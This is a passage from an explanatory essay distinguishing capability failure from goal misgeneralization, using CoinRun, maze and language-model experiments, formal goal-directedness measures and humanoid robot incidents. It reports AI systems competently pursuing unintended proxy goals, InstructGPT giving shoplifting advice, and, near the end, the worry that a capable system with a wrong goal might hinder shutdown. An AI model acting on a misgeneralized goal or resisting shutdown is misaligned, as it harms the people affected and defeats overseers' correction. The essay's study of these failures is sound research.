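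Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, averaged the results over ten training runs, and varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. An agent trained with the coin always at the end again ran to the end. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's average reward over 1,000 games hardly changed, so it must have earned that reward by bumping into coins along its path. But if the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20 percent of each training level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. In the paper's accompanying recordings, *coinrun videos*, the agent with the wrong goal still dodges monsters and obstacles, then gets no reward because the game runs out of time.

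In CoinRun the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly throughout training. Koch and colleagues also tested a proxy that only helped the agent reach the goal, using a maze game with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, while the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

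In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, a display in the corner of the screen. One possible reason is that the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards during training, so collecting keys gave it a more frequent learning signal.

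Koch and colleagues name three conditions for goal misgeneralization:

- training is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations;
- some proxy roughly tracks the reward in training;
- the proxy and the reward come apart in use.

An agent trained without enough variety tends to memorise sequences of actions, which stop working when the situation changes, causing a capability failure. Even when all three conditions hold, goal misgeneralization may not occur, because the agent may still learn the intended goal. It is more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy is simpler than the true reward or occurs more often.

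### Three definitions

Koch and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximise a reward *R* that earns little of it after a distribution shift. If this happens because the agent still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward *R′*, the failure is goal misgeneralization, and *R′* is the agent's "behavioral objective".

The word "appears" needs a limit, since one could invent an objective for any behaviour, even a random one. Koch and colleagues take this limit from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict what it does. This excludes an objective that rewards whatever the system does, because nobody could write it down without already knowing the behaviour. The agent does not have to represent the goal internally.

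The later version of the paper makes this precise with a framework called "agents and devices". It compares two explanations of a record *τ* (tau), the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

p_agent(*τ*) = sum over all goals *g* of w(*g*) × p(*τ* | *g*)

p_device(*τ*) = sum over all devices *d* of w(*d*) × p(*τ* | *d*)

In the first line, w(*g*) is a goal's weight before anyone looks at the record, and p(*τ* | *g*) is the probability that a system pursuing *g*, with some random actions mixed in, would produce this record. A device in the second line is a table that assigns an action to each observation, again with some randomness, and has no goal. A single goal can predict a whole path, but a table predicts it only if every entry is right, and there are so many possible tables that each starts with a tiny weight. Purposeful behaviour therefore favours the agent explanation.

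An agent with a low test reward has misgeneralized its goal if the agent explanation fits its behaviour better than the device explanation does, and has had a capability failure if the device explanation fits better. Koch and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose sensible weights for the goals and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. They call a model *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could train a model from scratch. Tuning could mean rewording the instructions or training on a small amount of extra data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization requires three things in the new setting: the model is capable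 of the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Shah and colleagues differ from Koch and colleagues mainly in requiring that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal. Suppose the coin lies on a high ledge, and the CoinRun agent has never learned the jump needed to reach it and could not learn it quickly. The agent runs past the ledge to the end of the level. Koch and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization because the agent earns no reward and clearly heads for the far right, whereas Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure because the agent could not have fetched the coin.

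*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) draws the distinction informally. In capability misgeneralization, its term for capability failure, a policy acts incompetently outside its training distribution. In goal misgeneralization, the policy's behaviour competently advances "a high-level goal, but not the intended one". This definition does not require that the policy could have achieved the intended goal, so the agent that runs past the ledge has misgeneralized its goal by this definition too.

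One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows both failures in the same agent. In a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles, the agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order.

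Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent also followed this bot, avoiding the obstacles without trouble but collecting repeated penalties. Its observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong. This was goal misgeneralization, with following the partner as the proxy. But when Shah and colleagues turned the agent's observations upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which they classify as capability misgeneralization.

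The upside-down case rather badly fits the definition of capability used by Shah and colleagues, which they call provisional. Turning an image over is a simple change, and a little extra training might well teach the agent to cope with it. If so, the agent would count as capable of its task under the definition even while it was stuck. The case still isn't goal misgeneralization, because the agent's behaviour isn't consistent with any other goal. But "capability failure" could mean either that the agent has lost the skill or that it still has the skill but doesn't show it in its behaviour.

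DeREK's flailing probably counts as a capability failure under all three definitions, if Liv's account is right. The movement did not obviously serve any goal, and a policy for standing or walking could not have done either in the air. By Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, though, the policy may have been capable of hanging quietly, if a little extra training would have taught it to.

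### Evidence from larger models

The agents in these experiments are small networks that play simple games, all from before 2025. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they point out that such examples provide little evidence about how likely the failure is in practice.

They do include two much larger models, both language models that are now several years old. One is Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Shah and colleagues showed it ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" and gave the right answer after the user replied. Because it could do the arithmetic, Shah and colleagues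 describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering.

The other is InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers during training to put helpfulness first. If the raters preferred the harmful answers, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the reward. Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

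So the evidence for larger models consists of one fairly clear but trivial case and one ambiguous case. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) came to a similar view of the whole field at the time. It found the known examples of goal misgeneralization sparse and open to interpretation, and found none that had caused real-world harm.

### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

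Researchers infer these goals from behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits several goals. The CoinRun agent might be heading for the far right, for the wall at the end of the level, or simply to the right. Koch and colleagues investigated this using the *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the policy. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of a level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was there.

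This suggests that the wall was the goal. To test this, Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same training, and anyone who had described the agent's goal as "reach the wall" would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

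Koch and colleagues found the same problem when they trained an agent to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then made it choose between an object with the right colour and one with the right shape. It nearly always chose the one with the right colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this choice in a simpler maze, where they could train more than 1,000 agents.

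Researchers trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values and the mazes it trains on. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, which looks like a preference for colour. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, which looks like a preference for shape.

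Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to how computers store colours. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and both work equally well in training. A green line does not show up in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red chooses the yellow gem. In a further experiment, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for about half of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line (R² = 0.56). "Prefers colour" and "prefers shape" were both poor descriptions of what these agents had learned, and which grid an agent relied on was largely a matter of chance.

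Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving through the maze efficiently. A researcher who had trained only that agent might have drawn a general conclusion from it.

Shah and colleagues' definition allows for a model's behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once. For many purposes, a rough description of the goal is enough. The prediction that the agent would run past the coin was correct whether it was heading for the wall or just moving right. Further tests can rule out some of the candidate goals, as the permeable wall and the coloured lines did, but the conclusion holds only for the kinds of situation that somebody has tested.

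A more radical objection is that the agents may not have goals at all. In an interview that Hadshar cites, Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, said that researchers can present a system as having learned the wrong goal but cannot establish that it has learned one: "Maybe it's just following the wrong heuristic or something." She described the term as a kind of shorthand. Hadshar replies that this may not matter, since a sufficiently capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes. That seems right as long as the behaviour stays the same, but it helps less in predicting what the system will do in an untried situation, where a goal and a heuristic may lead to different actions.

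### A wrong goal can look like incompetence

Hadshar also argues that the two failures are often hard to separate, because a system with the wrong goal tends to be incompetent too. Her example is a program that classified pictures of skin lesions. Its developers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization because the program was supposed to detect tumours and detected rulers instead. But a program that looks for rulers is bad at recognising cancer once the pictures are more varied, and a doctor who used it would call it incompetent.

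Both descriptions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on which skill one has in mind. The program could still find rulers, but that doesn't show whether it could also recognise malignant tissue and relied on the ruler only because this was easier. The answer is easier to see in CoinRun, because the intended goal and the proxy need the same skills. Watching the agent jump over obstacles is enough to conclude that it could have fetched the coin. A classifier only outputs a label, so there is no shared skill to observe.

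A walking controller is closer to the classifier in this respect. Staying upright is both its main skill and a large part of its goal, so if a robot falls over, it is hard to tell from its behaviour alone whether it has lost the skill or the goal.

Sometimes both failures occur together. The agent that tried to reach the keys in its inventory display pursued the wrong goal and could not have reached it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found that the same change could affect agents differently. When they offered a blue line and a yellow gem, some but not all of the 100 agents lost their ability to move through the maze efficiently.

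Hadshar concludes that if a badly wrong goal makes a system incompetent, developers are unlikely to deploy it. This assumes that they notice the incompetence in time. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a region near the upper right corner, and they varied the size of that region. During testing, the cheese could be anywhere. The agents trained with their method earned the full training reward of 10 at every region size, but their test reward varied. A developer who saw only the training scores could not have told which agents were heading for the corner.

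Commenters on *2-D Robustness* pushed the objection further. One asked why misclassifying a picture of a panda should count as a capability failure, when it could equally be described as a failure to acquire the objective of classifying pandas accurately. Another replied with the example of robots that plan their movements by searching for the plan that scores highest on a reward formula engineers wrote by hand. In unfamiliar surroundings, such robots often do badly because the search fails to find a good plan. The formula is still in the code, so the objective has not changed.

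The same commenter conceded that behaviour alone would not settle even this case. Someone who watched the robot and assumed it was planning perfectly would infer a different reward from the one in the code. But people can usually also look at the design, or retrain the system a little and see what changes. This is a good answer for systems that people can inspect and experiment on, but not for a robot they know only from a video.

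### The four combinations

With each axis reduced to kept or lost, there are four combinations:

| | Intended goal kept | Intended goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability kept** | A CoinRun agent trained with coins in the last 20 percent of the level collects coins anywhere | A CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end runs past it |
| **Capability lost** | A planning robot with the right reward formula fails to find a good plan in unfamiliar surroundings | A planning agent misjudges both what its actions will do and which results are worth having |

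The last cell may not mean anything. Koch and colleagues and Shah and colleagues treat a goal as only a description of competent behaviour. On that definition, a system that behaves incoherently has no goal, so nobody could say whether it had kept or lost the intended one, and the two cells in the bottom row would describe the same case.

The last cell is meaningful for systems in which the goal is a separate part. Ngo and colleagues describe PlaNet, an agent from 2018 that chooses its actions with three learned models. The first estimates the current state, the transition model predicts the state an action will lead to, and the reward model predicts that state's reward. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each with the transition model, and scores that outcome with the reward model.

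In a new environment, an agent's transition model, its reward model, or both can be wrong. If only the transition model is wrong, the agent plans badly toward the right goal. If only the reward model is wrong, it plans well toward the wrong goal. An agent with both models wrong might look from outside just like one with only a wrong transition model. Improving the transition model would fix the agent whose reward model is right, but the other would start to pursue the wrong goal competently.

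*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes planning agents on the border of this cell, which generate intermediate targets and then try to reach them. Zhao found that most of these agents accepted whatever targets they generated, including impossible ones, and often acted erratically as a result. Someone watching would see only incompetence, even though the agent was pursuing a definite target. Performance improved significantly when Zhao added a component that rejects targets it estimates to be infeasible.

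The controller in the worked example, *a* = −2*x*, belongs in the bottom left cell when it thrashes. Its rule is simple enough to read, and it still pushes the error toward zero at every step. Nobody has read DeREK's network this way, and if REK followed the standard recipe, the robot stores no reward formula that an engineer could look up. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far networks trained without a separate model of the world contain implicit goals. Until someone answers that question for a walking controller, no one can say whether a thrashing robot is still trying to stand.

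## How to tell incompetence from pursuit of a wrong goal

According to Popular Science, the robot DeREK was probably not trying to break free of its harness when it flailed, though observers on social media thought it was. The talk show *Real Time With Bill Maher* also picked up the clip.

The OECD's incident database contains similar readings of the factory clip. The machine-written entry *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* describes a "rogue" robot "attempting to free itself". Another entry, apparently about the same clip, says the robot "unexpectedly attacked an engineer", then attributes the movement to badly tuned algorithms meant to rebalance it.

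### What an escape attempt would look like

A robot trying to escape would direct its effort at the harness, for instance by reaching for the strap or bracing against the frame. If somebody moved the strap from the head to the hip, the robot would redirect its effort to the hip. Once free, it would stop struggling.

We can check almost none of this from the videos. Each shows one robot in one harness, and both robots seem to have stayed attached, so nobody saw what they would do when free. DeREK brought down its crane and the factory robot dragged its stand along, but heavy limbs flailing on a light frame would do that without any aim, so the damage fits both incompetence and pursuit of a wrong goal. Flailing with all four limbs is a poor way to undo a strap, which is some evidence against an escape attempt, though a clumsy attempt might look just as bad.

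The policy's inputs are better evidence. A policy that receives only the readings on Morgenstein's list, such as joint angles and the direction of gravity, cannot locate a strap or a person, so it cannot aim at either. The public accounts do not include the inputs DeREK's policy received, but if it followed the standard recipe, it had no information about where the harness was.

### Comparing an agent with a device

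The "agents and devices" framework, which Koch and colleagues used to define goal misgeneralization, comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They applied it to a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The calculation has four steps:

1. List the devices. A device chooses its next move from the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves for each, which gives 4²⁴ possible tables, more than 10¹⁴.
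2. List the agents. Each has one balloon as its goal and takes a best move toward it, except for some share of mistakes.
3. Calculate how probable the observed moves are under the devices as a group and under the agents as a group.
4. Start from even odds and update them with Bayes' rule. The probability of an agent is then the agents' figure divided by the sum of both figures.

The table gives the results as "surprise", the negative natural logarithm of the probability from step 3. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The last two rows come from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the CoinRun paper, for which Orseau ran a similar calculation.

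| Behaviour | Surprise, devices | Surprise, agents | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.999 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |
| Goes to where the goal was in training | 30 | 14.1 | 0.9999 |
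| Has memorised one path and gets stuck elsewhere | 69 | 72 | 0.07 |

The calculation correctly separates the two failures in the last rows. It also classifies a clumsy path, almost twice as long as necessary, as an agent's. But its result for erratic behaviour is weak. The odds favour a device by only about 12 to 1 for the random moves and 14 to 1 for the memorised path, compared with more than 200 million to 1 for running in circles. If a robot's thrashing is a regular swing, like the one in the worked example, a simple device model would predict it well and the odds would strongly favour a device. Neither model would predict irregular thrashing well.

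To use this test on DeREK, an engineer would need a record of observations and commands, a simulation of the robot on its crane, and a list of candidate goals. A wrong assumption about any of these can change the result. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned around and went to another. The device model's surprise was 64.5, while the agent model's was 92.1 if agents had to keep one goal and 30.3 if they could switch.

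Some systems can be described as either a device or an agent. Orseau and colleagues discuss Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can be described as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple. A balance controller is similar, because "push against the tilt" is about as simple as "keep the tilt at zero".

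The agent model also needs an assumption about what the agent believes. In the worked example, the controller's corrections, *a* = −2*x*, were three times too large for the new gain of *b* = 1.5, but they would have been exactly right for the training gain of 0.5. A model of an agent that expects the training gain would predict every action perfectly. Orseau and colleagues' general framework allows for agents with an imperfect picture of their environment, but their experiments calculate the agents' best moves from the true grid.

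### Moving the supposed target

A simpler test is to move the system's supposed goal and see whether its behaviour follows. In CoinRun, moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing it, and making the wall permeable ruled out the wall as the goal.

Repeating the test in different settings is necessary because infinitely many reward functions can fit an agent's behaviour in a single environment. Some of this ambiguity is permanent, since doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The rest arises when the same behaviour is best for two substantively different reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can choose further environments can remove this second kind of ambiguity, in some cases with only a few environments. But the proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally,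 which is not a reasonable assumption for a thrashing robot.

An engineer could test a hanging robot by attaching the strap at a different point or by putting a dummy on the other side of the frame. The dummy is the cleaner test because moving the strap changes the forces on the body, and a balance controller would react to those forces even if the strap were not its target. After moving the strap, the engineer would therefore have to check whether the limbs went to its new position, not just whether their movement changed. If the limbs did not go there, the engineer could rule out the strap as a target, but the robot could still be competently pursuing something else.

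Changing the starting point also helps distinguish the two. A system that has learned to go to a fixed place should get there from anywhere, while one that has memorised a path gets lost, as in the last two rows of the table. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, robot arms kept reaching for an object's old location, which could come from a wrong goal, "go to the old location", or from a memorised movement. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0 almost always failed when only the arm's starting pose changed. An arm that could competently reach the old location should have done much better, so π0's behaviour is better explained by a memorised movement, which is a capability failure.

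### Retraining the system briefly

Engineers can also test for capability with the definition Shah and colleagues proposed, by retraining the failing system in the new situation and seeing whether it learns much faster than one trained from scratch.

REK could do this with DeREK's policy by adding a crane to the simulation, but the comparison might not mean much. Hanging quietly is easy, because a network that always outputs zero holds every joint near the standing pose. A fresh network might learn this as quickly as the old one, or faster, since it wouldn't have to unlearn walking. The test is more useful for difficult skills, such as recovering from a pull at the head.

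Quick retraining can also repair a wrong goal, so its success does not show which fault the system had. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples in a grid where monsters chased it, and it could collect shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, now useless, at the expense of apples. Another agent, trained from the start on 100-step episodes, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. Here more varied training corrected the goal, though the first agent's skills were already fine.

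The behaviour before retraining therefore matters too. In their examples of goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues attributed a goal to a system only if it scored nearly optimally on some non-trivial task. It is hard to name a task that DeREK's thrashing performs that well. Damaging the crane is the best candidate, but a robot that was good at that would presumably not need to move all its limbs.

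### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, that there is cheese on one side, and that the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The calculation compares this mouse with a family of imaginary mice, each of which chooses a move with a probability proportional to

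exp(β × utility)

The *utility* is 1 if the move leads to the cheese and −1 if it does not, and *β* sets how much the utility influences the choice. The imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one has a β of about 0.69, which makes it go toward the cheese 80 percent of the time too. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this mouse gives to the real moves, minus the same figure for random guessing:

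(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both results are equally unlikely to happen by chance.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The calculation requires running different policies in the environment, so a video alone is not enough. The result also depends on what the observer treats as a possible goal. Any system that always reacts in the same way gets the highest possible score if the "goal" is to produce exactly the actions it produces, so thrashing would easily get that score too. The score also applies only to the situations where someone measured it. The researchers suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behaviour after interventions, which would combine the score with the test of moving the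 target, but they leave this to future work.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that such measures confuse being directed at a goal with being able to reach it. One example is a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, so nothing it does could reveal the craving. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a zero does not show that the goal is absent. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity and that a score only describes how well a particular formal model fits a system.

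With no floor under it, a robot hanging from a crane can hardly change the tilt of its torso by moving its legs. Its standing policy would therefore score near zero for keeping the torso upright, whatever the network had learned.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to control for ability when measuring goal-directedness. They separately test whether a language model has the skills a task requires, estimate how well it could do the task with them, and compare this with how well it does. The shortfall indicates how far the model fails to use its abilities. They found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look instead at how much a model's errors vary between attempts.

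To tell whether a flailing robot controller is incompetent or pursuing a wrong goal, one would first check whether it can hold the robot's limbs still in the air at all. If it cannot, the flailing is no evidence about its goal.

### When a wrong belief looks like a wrong goal

Suppose that the worked controller has its normal gain of 0.5 but its sensor reads 0.5 too low. When the true error is *x*, the controller receives *x* − 0.5 and responds with the action −2(*x* − 0.5). The next error is

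*x* + 0.5 × [−2(*x* − 0.5)] = 0.5

Unless the motor reaches its limit, the system goes to an error of 0.5 in a single step and stays there, because the sensor now reads zero. To an observer, it looks like a competent controller whose goal is an error of 0.5.

Another controller has an accurate sensor and the rule *a* = −2(*x* − 0.5), which an engineer has deliberately built to hold the error at 0.5. The two systems produce the same action for every true error. Changing the starting point or the gain of both does not distinguish them. With a gain of 1.5, for instance, both swing around 0.5 in the same way.

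The behavioural tests all give the same result for both systems. An agent model with 0.5 as its goal predicts both perfectly, and changing one number would repair either. By Shah and colleagues' definition, even the system with the faulty sensor has misgeneralized its goal, because it could easily learn to hold the error at zero but holds it at 0.5 instead. Yet its rule still has zero as its target. A definition based only on behaviour therefore counts a wrong belief as a wrong goal whenever the resulting behaviour is competent.

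To tell the two systems apart, an engineer must replace the sensor or check its accuracy. If the engineer installs an accurate sensor, the first system settles at zero, while the second stays at 0.5. Alternatively, the engineer can let the system settle and compare the sensor's reading with an independent measurement. A reading of 0 at a true error of 0.5 means the controller has the right target but the wrong information. Adding another known error to the sensor would not help, because it shifts both systems by the same amount.

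The same check would work for the factory robot. If the tether upset its sense of balance, its controller may still have had the goal of staying upright but lacked the competence to do so while its head was being pulled. The robot's log would contain its estimate of its tilt, and the video shows roughly how far the torso actually tilted. If the log recorded a fall while the torso was upright, and the motor commands were the right response to the recorded fall, then the controller still had the goal of staying upright but was acting on a wrong estimate.

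People who study human choices have the same problem. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together from movements through a simple grid. A program that treats every deviation from the best path as random error may infer the wrong preferences, because some deviations come from false beliefs. Even with a better model, there are often several explanations for a small set of actions, and the human judges in the study recognised this.

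Extra assumptions can settle the question. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer who knows what people want can work out what they believe. Researchers have used this approach to infer how professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, think different serves affect their chances. Conversely, an observer can recover a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the person in two sufficiently different environments, provided that the person's beliefs are correct. In the sensor example, the beliefs are wrong in every environment, so this method would return the wrong goal with no indication of error.

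*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows theoretically that even if an agent acts on an internal model of the world, its past behaviour only narrows down what it will do in a new environment.

Reading a system's beliefs from its internal activity may get around these limits. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grids with walls, and trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were right for about 70 percent of the cells and placed the model and the goal close to their true positions.

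Arghal and colleagues then found that, on average, 57.9 percent of the model's bad moves would have been among the best moves if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. In these cases the model may have been heading for the right goal with a wrong map. The share was only 37.4 percent in the most maze-like grids.

Some of the matches in that figure would occur by chance, because several moves are often equally good in an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, which suggests that the reconstruction misses some of the information the model encodes. When Arghal and colleagues altered the model's activity at a single layer, its moves did not change, so they have not shown that the reconstructed map guides its moves.

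The model may also have pursued a wrong goal in the grids. When Arghal and colleagues left a key in a grid without a door, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its bad moves there went toward the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Checking beliefs may be easier in one respect for walking controllers, because most of their inputs are physical quantities, such as joint angles, that an engineer can compare with independent measurements.

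### The kicking robots

In three other incidents, a robot kicked a person, which looks more purposeful than the thrashing. But a robot can kick someone by carrying out a commanded movement well, in which case it is neither incompetent nor pursuing a wrong goal.

In December 2025, news outlets reported that a Unitree G1 robot had kicked an engineer in the groin while copying his movements during a test in China. Some headlines said the robot had rebelled. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) collects machine-written summaries of the press reports. The summaries differ on the cause. One attributes the kick to a technical delay that mistimed the movement, another attributes it to an error in measuring distance, and several just call it a malfunction.

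If the engineer kicked and the robot copied him, the robot did what the test required, and the mistake was that he stood within reach. Comparing his recorded movements with the robot's joint angles would show whether it copied him. If the two match after a short, constant delay, the controller was tracking him well, though the delay could still have made the test dangerous. If they don't match, the controller failed at copying.

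A robot, probably a G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen during a public performance in Xinjiang on 1 June 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026), the robot was performing martial-arts-style movements near children without clear barriers, and the boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. Nobody has established the exact cause.

*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) embeds a post that says the robot "goes rogue". The article's subheading reports that engineers say it was working "as intended", but the article names no engineer and does not return to the claim. The claim is still plausible, because a robot that plays back a fixed routine kicks at the same moment whether or not a child is standing there. Rerunning the routine with a dummy in a different place would show whether the kick follows the dummy.

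The incident from September 2026 is harder to interpret, because the robot kicked twice. Khaama Press reports that an engineer was operating a humanoid by remote control at a demonstration in China when it swung a leg at him, and he stepped aside. Seconds later it kicked toward him again and knocked the controller out of his hands. He picked it up and regained control, and the robot ended the demonstration with a martial-arts bow. Nobody was hurt, and neither the authorities nor the developers have announced a cause.

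The robot's second kick, just after the engineer moved, looks like aiming, but a routine containing two kicks would look the same if he had not moved far enough. The bow at the end fits a routine that was still running. The engineer could also have pressed the wrong button. The robot's command log would show whether the kicks belonged to a stored sequence or followed an input from the remote control. If they did neither, the next step would be to check whether the robot turned toward the engineer's new position between the kicks, and whether it had any sensor that could have detected where he was.

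## Whether an incompetent failure is less dangerous

Several researchers who distinguish capability failure from goal misgeneralization consider the latter more dangerous. Mikulik's reason, in *2-D Robustness*, is that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective might hinder people's attempts to shut it down. Mikulik adds that total confusion in a new situation may be preferable for some systems. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with a wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states", while capability failures risk only accidents.

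The argument has three premises:

1. A competent system can steer toward states that chance would rarely produce.
2. An incompetent system cannot steer.
3. The worst outcomes need steering.

If all three are true, incompetence limits the harm that a system can do.

### How bad a wrong goal can get

For the claim about arbitrarily bad states, Langosco and colleagues cite *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which models a person giving a robot an incomplete objective. The person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The robot's objective, called the proxy, covers only some of these attributes.

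One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16, and that none can fall below 0. As the system moves resources to the first two attributes, it may reach 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. If it continues until the proxy is at its maximum, the attributes end at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The proxy has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start. A system too weak to move resources past the point where all four attributes equal 5 would have raised the total.

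The loss in this example is small because the neglected attributes cannot fall far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the total value can end up below any given level under two conditions. Any sufficiently large change to the world must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough.

How much harm a wrong goal can do therefore depends on the agent's surroundings as well as on the agent. The CoinRun agent could do little worse than miss a coin, because the game contains little else that anyone cares about. The proof also assumes that the robot eventually maximizes its proxy, so it applies only to competent robots. In the model, a person writes down the proxy, whereas in goal misgeneralization the system acquires it in training. This difference probably has little effect on the amount of harm, since a neglected attribute is damaged in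 the same way wherever the proxy came from.

### What chance can do

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, suggests measuring steering by the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the system's preferences as the outcome it achieved. If that fraction is one in a million, the system has exerted about 20 bits of optimization, because 2 to the power of 20 is about a million.

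Suppose some harm requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so random action causes the harm about once in 1.05 million tries, while a system that always chooses correctly needs one try. This supports the first premise, but the amount of protection depends on how often the system can try. At fifty actions a second, each try takes a fifth of a second, and random action would take about two and a half days on average to cause the harm. If the harm required twenty correct choices, random action would take about 14,000 years.

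These figures are for a system with no skill. A system that makes the right choice half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten right choices in a row, and one that is right nine times out of ten has a 35 percent chance. A failure that removes only part of a system's competence may leave it still capable of elaborate harm.

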